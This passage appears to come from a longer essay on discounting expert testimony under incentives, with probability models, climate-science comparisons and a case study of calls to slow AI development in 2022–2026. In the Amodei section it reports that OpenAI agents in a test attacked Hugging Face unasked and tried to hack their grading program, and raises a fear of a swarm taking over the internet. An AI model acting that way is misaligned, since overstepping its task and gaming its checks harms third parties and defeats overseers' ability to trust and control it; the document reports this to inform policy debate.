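An employee's choices other than resigning can reveal more about what she believes. If she thinks resigning alone would be pointless, she can still support rules that would bind every company, including her own. If she really believes there is a 70 per cent chance of extinction within three years, she also has little reason to save for a pension. Neither test is conclusive, because an employee who supports common rules may just want to burden a rival, and one who saves may be planning for the 30 per cent chance of survival.

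### Checking the reasons

An expert's reasons can be useful even to someone who knows nothing about her motives. One test is whether she applies the same standard to ideas that suit her. If the surgeon rejects the pill because its trials lasted only two years, the patient can ask how long the trials of the operation lasted. If they lasted one year, the length of the trials can't be why she prefers the operation. The pill may still be worse, but the patient should give that reason less weight.

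It also helps to ask what would change the expert's mind. She might dismiss a method because she expects it to fail on larger models, which others can test. If she says that no result could persuade her, her dismissal doesn't depend on the evidence.

When an outsider can't follow an expert's argument, a specialist without the same incentive may be able to. The outsider could remove the author's and employer's names, then ask the specialist to look for mistakes and important omissions. This combines two of the methods, because the author supplies the knowledge and the specialist has no reason to protect the conclusion.

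A poor explanation doesn't prove bias, because some experts recognise a bad idea from long experience but can't say what is wrong with it. The outsider then has to go back to the expert's track record, if there is one.

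## The objection that discounting excuses ignoring experts

The patient who doubts her surgeon could go on to doubt everyone else. The retired surgeon has a reputation to protect, the surgeons on fixed salaries may resent colleagues who earn more, and the researchers who ran the drug trials may have hoped for more grants. If she never wanted the pill, she can find a reason to ignore anyone who recommends it.

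Every expert works for someone, cares what some colleagues think, and has said things in public that she would not want to retract. An outsider who looks for an incentive will therefore always find one. If he looks only when an expert disagrees with him, he can discount every disagreement and will never have to change his mind.

Small adjustments add up quickly. Imagine twenty equally good experts who are right three times in four when they speak freely. Ten work for organisations that want a yes to some question, and they say yes. The other ten work for organisations that want a no, and they say no. If each expert independently has a 50 per cent chance of giving her employer's answer whatever she thinks, the likelihood ratio for each verdict falls from 3 to 1.4. The two sides cancel out, so a listener who started undecided should stay undecided. If he discounts only the ten who say no, he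 will end up about 2,000 to 1 in favour of yes.

The pressure model discounts a dismissal made under pressure but not an endorsement, which can seem to justify this mistake. But the listener has to judge the direction of the pressure from facts such as who pays whom, not from whether he likes the answer. He must also allow for pressure towards his own side. Someone who discounts an AI company employee's dismissal of a halt should also discount an endorsement from a group that campaigns for one.

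### Climate science and AI companies

Climate contrarians, who deny that people are warming the planet or that the warming matters much, make an argument with the same form as the one about AI companies:

1. Nearly all the experts in a field dismiss an idea.
2. Those experts would lose money or standing by endorsing it.
3. Their dismissal is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

Levy takes the contrarians' version seriously, although he thinks they are wrong about the climate. Many scientists depend for part of their pay on "soft money", grants that they have to keep winning, and they also want prestige. He thinks no one could understand the replication crisis, in which many published findings failed when other researchers repeated the studies, without supposing that scientists often have motives besides truth. Contrarians add that climate scientists hide their doubts or go along with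 their colleagues, and that journals keep dissenters out.

A contrarian could also use the shared-pressure model, in which unanimity can be a sign that nobody was free to disagree. Good and bad uses of the argument have the same form, so the outsider has to look at the facts of each case to tell them apart.

One such fact is whether the expert's money depends on her conclusion. A grant pays a climate scientist to study a question, and she usually keeps it whatever she finds. An AI company employee's shares may lose value if the world adopts the idea she is judging. Contrarians reply that alarm brings money to the whole field. That could justify some care with the most alarming forecasts, but it is a much weaker incentive than owning shares in the company.

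It also matters whether people with the opposite incentive agree. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes (2023) compared forecasts that Exxon's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with later temperatures, and judged 63 to 83 per cent of them accurate. Those scientists had no financial reason to predict warming. In the pressure model, an expert whose employer wants her to endorse an idea dismisses it only when she is free to speak and privately rejects it, so her dismissal keeps its full ratio of 3. Agreement from such people is the best answer to the suspicion that experts agree because they face the same pressure. Researchers outside AI companies disagree with one another about whether the companies should stop, so their opinions can't confirm those of the staff in the same way.

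Levy doubts that much follows from a common defence of climate science, that anyone who overturned the consensus would become famous. No single result could overturn so broad a theory, so a dissenter would need a research programme lasting many years and help from many other laboratories. Social and financial pressure could make that programme hard to start.

Sceptics have checked some important parts of the case for human-caused warming. The physicist Richard Muller distrusted earlier temperature records and started a project at Berkeley to re-examine them, partly funded by a foundation of Charles Koch, whose company refines oil. In 2011 the project confirmed the warming, and a year later Muller wrote that people were almost entirely responsible for it. An employee who made a convincing case for halting AI might win admiration outside her company, but her employer would have little reason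 to fund the work.

Finally, climate scientists have several independent lines of evidence. Physicists have known since the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide absorbs heat. Thermometers, ocean buoys, satellites and shrinking glaciers all show warming. The upper atmosphere has cooled while the air below it has warmed, which greenhouse gases would cause and a brighter sun would not. A common incentive could explain this agreement only if it had distorted several sciences in the same direction. By contrast, an employee who says that a halt could never work is mostly predicting how governments and rival companies would behave. She may be right, but nobody can check her prediction with an instrument.

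These facts justify a small discount for climate scientists and a much larger one for AI company staff on the subject of a halt. Levy would object that novices can't reliably apply such tests. He thinks novices who choose between rival experts make much the same mistake as experts who judge questions outside their field, which philosophers call epistemic trespassing. He also points out that disputes tend not to last when outsiders can easily see who has the better record. The disputes that last are therefore those in which easy tests have failed or somebody has worked to confuse the public, as the oil industry's allies did.

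Levy is right that outsiders depend on someone they trust even to learn what Exxon's scientists predicted. But his argument counts against both confident discounting and confident deference, since a novice who can't judge whether an incentive matters has no grounds to assume it doesn't. He also accepts that outsiders may distrust a field that shows clear signs of corruption, such as a bad record across the whole field.

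### When citing a motive is a fallacy

An estate agent who will earn a commission if a buyer takes a flat tells him it would rent for £1,500 a month. He has only her word for it, so her commission is a fair reason to give the estimate less weight. She then says that £18,000 a year on a price of £360,000 is a return of 5 per cent before costs. Her commission has no bearing on whether that arithmetic is right, so rejecting it because she profits from the sale would be the *ad hominem* fallacy, which is answering the person instead of the argument.

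A speaker's motive bears on her testimony, which the listener has to take on trust, but not on her arguments, whose steps he can check for himself. Many arguments contain some testimony, however. The agent's division is correct, but the 5 per cent also depends on the £1,500, which the buyer still has to accept on her word or check against other flats. He would commit another fallacy if he concluded from her commission alone that her figure must be wrong.

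This distinction removes much of the conflict between the rules that Salamon describes, because it is sound to take arguments at face value, and the dismissal rule applies to testimony. A newcomer can therefore answer a researcher's objections to a proposal without mentioning who pays the researcher, and still ask who pays the twenty colleagues who dismissed it without giving reasons.

### Seeing bias mainly in opponents

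The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, doubts that people are good at this sort of discounting, which he calls debunking. A debunker starts from the premise that someone is biased about a claim, and concludes that her testimony about it deserves less weight. Ballantyne is mainly interested in how the debunker could know that the premise is true, and he considers four routes to it:

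- **Dogmatic dismissal:** I am right, and she is as clever and well informed as I am, so only bias can explain her mistake.
- **Compelling evidence:** the evidence settles the question, she has seen it, and she still disagrees.
- **A biasing factor:** something that tends to bias people applies to her, and I know of nothing that would counteract it.
- **Self-exculpation:** one of us must be biased, and I am not, so she is.

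Dogmatic dismissal would let anyone reject any opponent, however expert. Compelling evidence justifies dismissing members of the Flat Earth Society, but few serious disputes are so one-sided.

Discounting an expert because of her salary treats the salary as a biasing factor. Ballantyne borrows an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which you hear two teenagers, Kirsten and Aksel, play in a music contest. You think Kirsten was clearly better. The man beside you prefers Aksel, but you learn that he is Aksel's father, so you give his opinion less weight. Ballantyne adds that if the father is also a professional contest judge, with special training in avoiding favouritism, being Aksel's father is no longer enough to show that he is biased.

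Ballantyne calls such training an "enlightening" factor, and he thinks a debunker should search properly for one before discounting an expert. People rarely do, because they expect those who disagree with them to be biased, so they look for evidence of bias. For an AI company employee, an enlightening factor might be a record of public statements that hurt her employer.

People are even less reliable when they judge themselves unbiased, because of the bias blind spot, a tendency to see bias much more easily in others than in oneself. People judge others by their behaviour but judge themselves by introspection, which doesn't reveal most biases. They also assume that they see the world as it is, so they conclude that a well-informed person who disagrees must have an ulterior motive. In one study of American and Canadian students, those who opposed the American president's decision to invade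 Iraq saw more self-interest in it than those who supported it did. People also like to think well of themselves. In another study, 94 per cent of college teachers rated their own work above average.

Ballantyne compares the debunker to a pilot flying a small plane above 10,000 feet, where a lack of oxygen can ruin her judgement without her noticing. Once she knows this, she can't restore her confidence in her fuel calculations by rechecking them. She needs something independent, such as an oxygen detector. In an early experiment he recounts, two scientists planned to spend an hour in a low-pressure chamber. Onlookers raised the pressure when they saw that the scientists had turned blue and could hardly stand. Their notes include an angry, barely legible complaint that someone had turned the tap.

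Thinking harder is a poor substitute for the detector. Psychologists recommend arguing against your first judgement, but warn that trying harder often makes people more convinced they were right.

Ballantyne concludes that people should be less confident in many of their controversial opinions, because they have good grounds for debunking fewer opponents than they would like. He still treats climate scientists sponsored by the oil industry as an easy case for debunking.

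His doubts apply most to someone who already has an opinion and wants to keep it. They apply less to a discount based on measurements, such as the gap between the conclusions of the tobacco industry's reviewers and those of other reviewers. An outsider can also decide how much weight to give an expert's endorsement or dismissal before learning which she gave. Better still, he can ask someone with no opinion about the idea to decide, much as journal editors step aside when a friend submits a paper. Ballantyne mentions that practice as a model, though he is unsure how to extend it to private beliefs.

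### Following an ideal consensus

Some people would settle the matter by giving their own judgement hardly any special weight, a view called epistemic modesty. Gregory Lewis, a former doctor who debated the view with Habryka at an effective altruism conference in 2018, described himself as a "modesty radical". If you put your rubbish out and see that none of your neighbours has, you conclude that you have the wrong day. Lewis thinks people should treat politics, religion and most other questions similarly. They should work out which groups of experts are relevant, estimate what an idealised consensus of those experts would be, and believe that. Their own impression should count no more than the opinion of one other equally well-informed person.

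Oliver Habryka, who works on online discussion platforms, agreed with much of this in principle but thought that people who tried it naively would get into trouble. One difficulty is deciding who the experts are. Most theologians believe in God, but most philosophers don't. Most philosophers of religion, who have spent the most time on the arguments, do believe, but perhaps religious people are more likely to choose that subject. Lewis conceded that people can "gerrymander" the class of experts by choosing whom to include so that they get the answer they wanted.

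The objection to discounting also applies to deference, because someone determined to keep a belief can choose whom to trust as easily as whom to distrust. Lewis suggested choosing experts by their predictive accuracy. By this standard, if superforecasters have a better record than intelligence analysts, a modest person should follow the superforecasters even though the analysts have higher status. The standard helps when forecasters have made many predictions about similar events, but they have not done so for a halt to AI.

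Lewis's word "idealised" also matters, because if some experts say what suits their employers, their public statements are a poor guide to the consensus they would reach without that pressure. A modest outsider would have to estimate the difference, which is the same task as discounting. Epistemic modesty is therefore a good reason to respect experts' judgement, but it doesn't justify ignoring their incentives.

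Lewis makes a stronger point when he warns that most people in his audience know less than a typical expert on the subject. Finding a bias in an expert does not make an outsider better informed. In the model, a dismissal under pressure of 0.5 is as strong evidence as the verdict of an unpressured person who is right 59 per cent of the time, whichever answer is correct. Without pressure the figure is 75 per cent, and at 0.8 it is 53 per cent. An outsider should have some evidence that he beats the figure for the pressure the expert faces before preferring his own opinion, though he can also combine the two opinions.

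### Whether a field rewards being right

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects modesty of this kind in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He thinks an outsider should ask whether people in a field have an incentive to find and act on the right answer. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson summarises the argument in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*. You should doubt a blogger who claims that IBM's shares are mispriced, because anyone who spotted the error could have made money by trading on it. But the blogger may well be right that the Bank of Japan has a bad policy, because even insiders who agreed would find it hard to act on what they knew.

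The book's longest example is about babies who need intravenous feeding. Yudkowsky argues that many in the United States died or suffered brain damage because the Food and Drug Administration had not approved a feed with the right mix of fats. He blames a chain of bad incentives among politicians, voters, journalists and funders that none of them could fix alone.

On this view, the dismissal rule works well in fields that resemble the stock market and badly in those that resemble the Bank of Japan. Climate science falls in between, since a successful dissenter would become famous, but only after years of work. AI companies reward staff for being right about which training method works, but have little reason to reward anyone for being right that the company should stop.

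Aaronson thinks Yudkowsky may blame incentives too often. In about two thirds of Aaronson's struggles with bureaucracies, he traced the problem to one person who could have solved it without making anyone worse off but chose not to.

A commenter on the review complained that Yudkowsky suspects everyone's incentives except his own. Aaronson replied that many people see themselves as the only disinterested party, and that the interesting ones are right in at least a few cases, which can make them worth hearing. That is a reason to listen to such people, but it doesn't help you tell whether you are one of them, because you could be biased without noticing, like Ballantyne's pilot, who felt fine.

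Another comment quotes Yudkowsky's claim that it takes far less work to find the right expert in an existing dispute than to make an original contribution to a healthy field. He and Levy can both be right despite the apparent conflict, because choosing between experts can be easier than doing research and still be too hard for most novices. The Bank of Japan was a relatively easy case, because prominent economists such as Paul Krugman and Ben Bernanke had already criticised its policy. Someone who sided with them was following experts who didn't work for the bank.

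### Three rules applied to 1,000 ideas

An outsider who hears that experts have dismissed an idea could drop the idea, ignore the dismissal, or discount the dismissal and examine the idea if the stakes are high enough. We can compare these three rules using 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are good, and the same illustrative experts as before, who privately reject 90 per cent of bad ideas and 30 per cent of good ones.

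| Pressure q (illustrative) | Bad ideas dismissed, of 900 | Good ideas dismissed, of 100 | Total dismissed | Dismissals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 810 | 30 | 840 | 96% |
| 0.5 | 855 | 65 | 920 | 93% |
| 0.8 | 882 | 86 | 968 | 91% |
| 1 | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 90% |

At q = 0.5, someone who drops every dismissed idea is right 93 per cent of the time, but this is weak evidence that the rule works well. He would be right 90 per cent of the time even if the experts dismissed everything without reading it, because 90 per cent of the ideas are bad. He also loses 65 of the good ideas, compared with 30 if the experts had spoken freely.

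Ignoring experts' dismissals would make sense if experts knew no more than anyone else, and Mizrahi comes close to saying they don't. To check that he had not picked only convenient studies, he searched a database for research on bias in experts and novices, and kept 17 of the 21 articles he found. Several supported his view that experts share novices' biases, and one found a bias that only experts had, an inability to set aside what they know when judging what others know. But an outsider who ignores experts because people are biased still has to rely on his own judgement, which is biased too.

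Which rule is best depends on what a good idea is worth and how much it costs to examine one. Say that examining an idea takes a day and always reveals whether it is good. At q = 0.5, the experts endorse 80 ideas, of which 35 are good, and all three rules have the outsider examine those. The rules differ over the 920 dismissed ideas:

- Under "drop whatever is dismissed", he examines none of them.
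- Under "ignore dismissals", he still gives each a 10 per cent chance, and examines them all if a good idea is worth more than 10 days.
- Under "discount, then examine if the stakes are high", he gives each a 7 per cent chance, and examines them all if a good idea is worth more than about 14 days.

The table shows the total value of the good ideas he finds, minus the days he spends looking.

| Value of a good idea | Drop | Ignore | Discount, then examine |
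|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| 12 days | 340 | 200 | 340 |
| 20 days | 620 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 days | 3,420 | 9,000 | 9,000 |

Dropping dismissed ideas is fine when little is at stake but very harmful when a lot is. At this level of pressure, ignoring dismissals wastes time only within a narrow range of stakes, but that range widens as pressure falls. If the experts were under no pressure and a good idea were worth 20 days, he would lose 240 days by examining everything they had rejected.

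### When the size of the discount matters

Discounting performs best in the table partly because the outsider knows q, which in practice he has to guess. But he often doesn't need a good guess. A dismissed idea has a 3.6 per cent chance of being good if the experts are under no pressure and a 10 per cent chance if the pressure is total. If a good idea is worth less than 10 times the cost of a look, he should drop the dismissed ones whatever the experts' motives. If it is worth more than 28 times the cost, he should examine them all the same. The experts' incentives affect his decision only when the value is between those two figures, although they still affect how likely he should think the idea is to be good.

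This answers much of the objection. When the stakes are high and examining an idea takes little time, an outsider can examine it without accusing anybody of bias or making the kind of judgement that Ballantyne and Levy distrust. In intermediate cases, misjudging the pressure on experts in either direction leads to large losses. If a good idea is worth 20 days, someone who assumes q = 0.5 when there is no pressure wastes 240 days, and someone who assumes no pressure when q is 0.5 misses a gain of 380 days.

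A quick check can make it worthwhile to examine less valuable ideas. If the check takes a tenth of a day per idea and passes 90 per cent of good ideas and 20 per cent of bad ones, he needs to spend a full day on only about 230 of the 920 dismissed ideas. Going through all 920 is then worthwhile if a good idea is worth more than about 5.5 days of his time, compared with 14 without the check.

The calculation so far assumes that an outsider's full examination is never wrong, which is unrealistic. If he recognises 90 per cent of good ideas but also approves 10 per cent of bad ones, he will approve about 59 good ideas and 86 bad ones from the 920. An idea that experts dismissed and that he likes after careful study therefore has only about a 41 per cent chance of being good. That may be enough reason to ask a specialist with no stake to look at it, but not to announce that the experts were wrong.

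A failed examination also makes it less likely that the next one will find the idea good. When an examiner this accurate rejects a dismissed idea, the idea's chance of being good falls from 7 per cent to under 1 per cent, and a second independent rejection takes it below 0.1 per cent. Scientists with different funders and instruments have repeatedly tested the claim that people are not warming the planet, and it has failed. A contrarian who cites climate scientists' grants as a reason for another full investigation is asking others to fund an examination that has already been done. If experts have dismissed an idea that nobody has examined, a first examination may still be worth funding.

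## A test case: slowing AI development, 2022 to 2026

In 2022, many people who feared that AI could kill everyone would not discuss slowing it down. By September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies were calling for a slower pace. This makes the idea a useful test of the dismissal rule, but people have used the phrase "slowing down AI" for three different proposals:

- a ban on the most advanced AI, lasting until researchers know how to build it safely
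- a pause now, in which companies stop or slow their work for a while
- preparation, meaning work on the agreements and technical tools that would let governments and companies slow down later

Someone can support preparation but oppose both a ban and a pause, so a long list of supporters means little until we know what they supported.

### "Of course not"

In December 2022, Grace reported that when people around her considered slowing AI down, they usually answered "of course not" and then seemed to avoid the subject. She agreed with another writer that the idea was close to taboo. She also warned that she had seen only her own part of a large community, and that some people were studying parts of the idea under other names.

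Grace used "slowing down" broadly, to include cutting general funding for AI, moving researchers from riskier to safer work, and halting some kinds of research until there was good reason to think them safe. She suspected that many people pictured sabotage or a world government instead, and so never considered duller options such as companies agreeing on when to hold back a product.

Her circle did have arguments. She collected many, some of them from the blogger Scott Alexander:

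- A campaign would mostly slow down the United States and the most careful companies, so more reckless developers would get there first.
- Countries would never agree, and even AI professors would be almost impossible to convince.
- A delay would buy only a few years.
- Safety research works best just before dangerous systems exist, so researchers should get close to building them and then stop.
- Advanced AI would protect humanity from other dangers.
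- Regulators don't understand the technology.

An outsider can examine each of these, so the response as a whole was not a bare dismissal. But the list also included a local incentive. People who worked on AI safety had friends who worked on making AI more capable, and they did not want to lose those friends' goodwill, which they thought helped keep companies careful. That concern may justify keeping quiet about an idea without being evidence that the idea is bad.

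Grace noticed other motives too. Some people hoped that AI would arrive in time to extend their own lives, some disliked sounding like Luddites, and some found building minds too interesting to give up. People can have these motives without working for an AI company, so an outsider who checked only for financial ties would have missed them.

She thought her circle was applying a double standard. People who had spent over a decade trying to design a godlike, perfectly good AI thought that persuading others not to build a dangerous one was too ambitious. She also pointed out that societies often hold back valuable technologies. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year, and hardly anyone tries to clone humans. These cases show that restraint is possible, but few of the technologies she listed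 offered a company or an army as large an advantage as AI might.

Grace had no strong view on whether anyone should slow AI down, though her first guess was "probably". When she argued about it in person, people tended to move towards her opinion. This suggests that some had rejected the idea without much thought, since a conversation should not have moved them much if they had already examined it thoroughly. They may also have been agreeing with her out of politeness.

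### Two open letters in 2023

In March 2023, an open letter asked AI developers to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, top researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported it, but Elon Musk was the only AI company leader who did.

Two months later, hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Time reported that the signatories this time included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

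These men had much the same evidence in May as in March, and the same financial interest in their companies. The biggest difference was that the May statement did not ask them to stop anything. We therefore can't infer that they thought AI was safe from their refusal to sign the March letter, or that they wanted to slow down from their signatures in May.

### What company staff said in September 2025

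In September 2025, people inside the companies gave a range of opinions in the forum discussion about whether safety researchers should speak out publicly. One Anthropic employee was about 70 per cent confident that a global moratorium would be better than the present situation, and would have been more confident if it started later. The employee thought a moratorium would work much less well if it didn't cover improvements in chips and algorithms, and preferred a slowdown by a factor of five to ten, with the option of a full pause. The employee was not campaigning for any of this in 2025, but wanted to prepare for a push if "warning shots" or public opinion made one possible.

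An OpenAI employee opposed a pause on its merits, arguing that it would deprive people of AI's benefits, break promises, and let computing power accumulate, so that progress would jump when the pause ended. The employee thought the chance of AI killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades was tiny, but would still support banning dangerous superintelligence in advance.

Nanda thought a ban was politically out of reach and expected other policies to do more good because governments were more likely to adopt them. He also doubted that making AI safe was so hard that every plan short of a ban would fail. He predicted that no more than 50 company employees would publicly ask for all the companies to be shut down. Soares replied that even a dozen respected people inside one company could change what their colleagues felt able to say.

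Another participant had signed the 2023 pause letter and now thought it premature. This person argued that any pause would probably be short, so it should come when researchers had better evidence of AI systems misbehaving and could use AI to study the problem. Calling for a pause too early might use up the political will for one.

Most of these people gave reasons, so an outsider had more to work with than "of course not".

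The following month, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. According to the Center for AI Safety, more than 50,000 people signed the call.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the companies could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then be too fast for anyone to control the resulting systems, and that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the technical tools and forms of governance that would let people control how fast automated AI development advances.

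The employees asked for preparation, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not call for a stop or a pause.

There were 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. *Pacing the Frontier*, by the programmer akrolsmir (2026), includes a copy of the list made that day, with 867 named signatures and 267 anonymous ones. The total was 1,224 a day later, and Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, later put it at 1,324.

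Anthropic's staff provided 533 of the first 1,134 signatures, OpenAI's 330, Google's 191 and Meta's 62. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an estimate by Andrew Trask of the share of each company's staff who had signed by that evening:

| Company | Signatures | Staff according to LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
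| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough. LinkedIn's totals depend on people keeping their own profiles up to date, and they include salespeople and recruiters as well as researchers. Google's total seems to cover only DeepMind, but its signatories came from across the company, including its cloud business, so probably less than 1.9 per cent of DeepMind's staff signed. Trask also counted signatures by searching the web page for each company's name, which could count someone twice if they had left a comment.

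About 96 per cent of the staff at these companies had not signed, though some may never have seen the request. Senior people signed at a much higher rate, according to thezvi. The senior signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. OpenAI said that progress might one day become so fast that the world would need to limit it. Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools.

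The signatories disagreed about what should happen next. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race if they are to survive. His colleague David Clyde feared every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon. But Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta, thought deliberate pacing might never be necessary and could do more harm than good if governments designed it badly. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet.

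Soares welcomed the letter but thought it far too soft. It opens by saying that AI could help create a much better future but that this is not guaranteed. He compared this to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge's chance of collapsing is 2 to 20 per cent or above 90 per cent, and begin by saying that it could greatly improve people's commutes. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control. thezvi also preferred that version, but thought the letter would have had many fewer signatures if it had used the word "stop".

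### Amodei's essay and the replies to it

On 12 September, Amodei went further and argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. And in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

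The attack happened during a test. Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their task. They also tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that was equally disobedient could take over the entire internet.

He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
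2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators. Amodei wanted companies to slow down now, but he said that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

He still thought the 2023 proposal for a pause had made little sense, because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of that period could not deceive people or attack computers to any significant degree, so studying them to learn how to control later ones would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thought current models could teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two might greatly reduce the danger.

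Altman agreed that AI companies needed to slow down, and promised to let outside evaluators in. Musk wrote "Dario is right". The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Hassabis also agreed, and that Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed outside auditors but did not want a handful of organisations to control the technology. The investor David Sacks and others questioned Amodei's motives.

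Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's point that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader has more to gain from a shared slowdown. If Anthropic were three months ahead and every company halved its pace, its rivals would need six months to reach Anthropic's current position. The leader's advantage can't explain why the heads of companies that were behind agreed, although they may have welcomed the chance to look responsible without giving up much.

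Companies had also begun to act. OpenAI interrupted some training of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, for about two weeks before releasing it to selected users. Fortune reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated attacks by their models, but that both were said to be working on more powerful models.

### Pressure, evidence or a milder request

Many people who dismissed slowing AI development in 2022 endorsed some form of it in 2026. This may be because the pressure on them had fallen, the evidence had changed, or they were agreeing to a milder request than the one they had rejected.

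| Explanation | What we should expect to see |
|---|---|
| Pressure fell | People say in public what they already believed, mostly where their employers approve. Outsiders' opinions don't change. |
| Evidence changed | People with no employer to please change their minds too, soon after the events they cite. |
| The request was milder | The signatories still disagree about a pause or a ban, and many would refuse to sign a call for either. |

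**Pressure.** Signing with many colleagues is much safer than speaking alone. If a company would punish at most five people over a letter, a lone signatory could be one of them, but each of 533 signatories would face a risk of less than 1 per cent. A chief executive's support makes punishment even less likely. Anthropic, whose chief executive signed, had the largest share of signatories. This may be because signing was safer there, or because Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI. Gao's opinion had not changed much, since he had already said in 2025 that he wished companies could coordinate to stop racing.

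Nearly a quarter of the first signatories withheld their names, a sign that the pressure had not disappeared, though some may have valued their privacy. The list also has no dates, so an outsider can't tell how many people signed before they knew their bosses approved.

A fall in pressure is at most part of the explanation, because it doesn't explain why the employers approved. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that many AI leaders think the pace may soon require a slowdown, but that no company can risk slowing down alone. A company that would lose customers by stopping first can safely support tools that would bind its rivals too. Governments had also begun to restrict individual companies. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay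 the full release of one of its own. Companies in that position may prefer common rules.

New evidence should also persuade people who don't work for AI companies, and it persuaded the writer thezvi. Before the attack on Hugging Face, he would have called it premature to force companies to slow down. Afterwards, he thought OpenAI might need to halt and fix severe problems with its models, and that Anthropic and others should check whether they needed to as well. He is only one person, and he already took the danger seriously.

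Some people had also said in advance what would change their minds. In 2025, the Anthropic employee was waiting for warning shots, and the participant who regretted the 2023 pause letter was waiting for better evidence of misbehaviour. The attack was the kind of event they had described. Amodei's argument that 2023 was too early conveniently excuses his refusal to support a pause then. He did not invent it for that purpose, since Grace had recorded a similar argument in 2022, but it may not have been his reason in 2023.

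The attack had been public for only about a week when the letter appeared, and most of the 70 comments that signatories left don't mention it. Many more wrote about how fast AI was progressing. Matthew Rahtz had worked on evaluating AI's abilities for three years, most recently at Google, and said the recent pace had still shocked him. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, said models were doing more of his team's work every month. So faster progress seems to have mattered more to the signatories than the attack, while the attack was one of the main reasons Amodei gave in September.

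A letter that makes a milder request can attract far more signatures even if neither opinions nor the pressure against signing has changed. Suppose that 50 of a company's 1,000 employees favour a ban, 500 favour preparation, and a tenth of each group dares to sign. A call for a ban would get 5 signatures, and a call for preparation 50.

The two statements of 2023 and the comments of people who signed in 2026 show how much wording can matter. One OpenAI employee called the 2026 letter the first of its kind that seemed reasonable, and added that they were not in favour of stopping. Nanda signed because he thought having the option of changing pace was obviously good, and he could say that without withdrawing anything he had said against a ban. The letter doesn't test his prediction about 50 employees, because nobody who signed it was asking for every company to be shut down.

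The milder request is probably the main reason more than 1,000 people signed in 2026, although Nanda could not imagine 50 signing something much stronger. The change in the evidence better explains why Amodei asked for more in September than in July. The fall in pressure probably had most effect on how many people gave their names. These are judgements, because nobody asked the same employees the same questions in 2022 and 2026. An anonymous survey that asked separately about a ban, a pause now and preparation, and repeated the questions every year, could show how much opinions had changed.

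### Why the change of opinion does not settle the question

When a company's staff risked something by supporting a slowdown, their support was strong evidence, because few would have given it insincerely. Once their chief executive has signed, some may sign to please him. In the earlier model, an expert who faces no pressure, or pressure only to dismiss, is 7 times as likely to endorse a good idea as a bad one. If there is a 50 per cent chance that she will endorse the idea whatever she thinks of it, that ratio falls to about 1.5. Everyone at the company would feel the same pressure, so the 533 signatures from Anthropic could add much less evidence than 533 independent ones would.

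Even sincere signatures show only that the signatories want the option of slowing down. Several of Grace's objections from 2022 have weakened. AI researchers can clearly be persuaded that the danger is serious, and if Amodei is right, researchers could now make good use of extra time. But nothing that happened in 2026 shows that rival countries would keep an agreement, that regulators could run one competently, or that progress wouldn't jump when it ended.

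Signatories raised some of these problems themselves. Alex Zhao of OpenAI thought coordinating American companies might be fairly easy, but an arms race with China was a much larger threat. Luke Drago of the AI company Thinking Machines warned that many proposals for a pause would leave control of AI in a few hands. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI feared that rules covering only public models would push the most advanced work out of sight.

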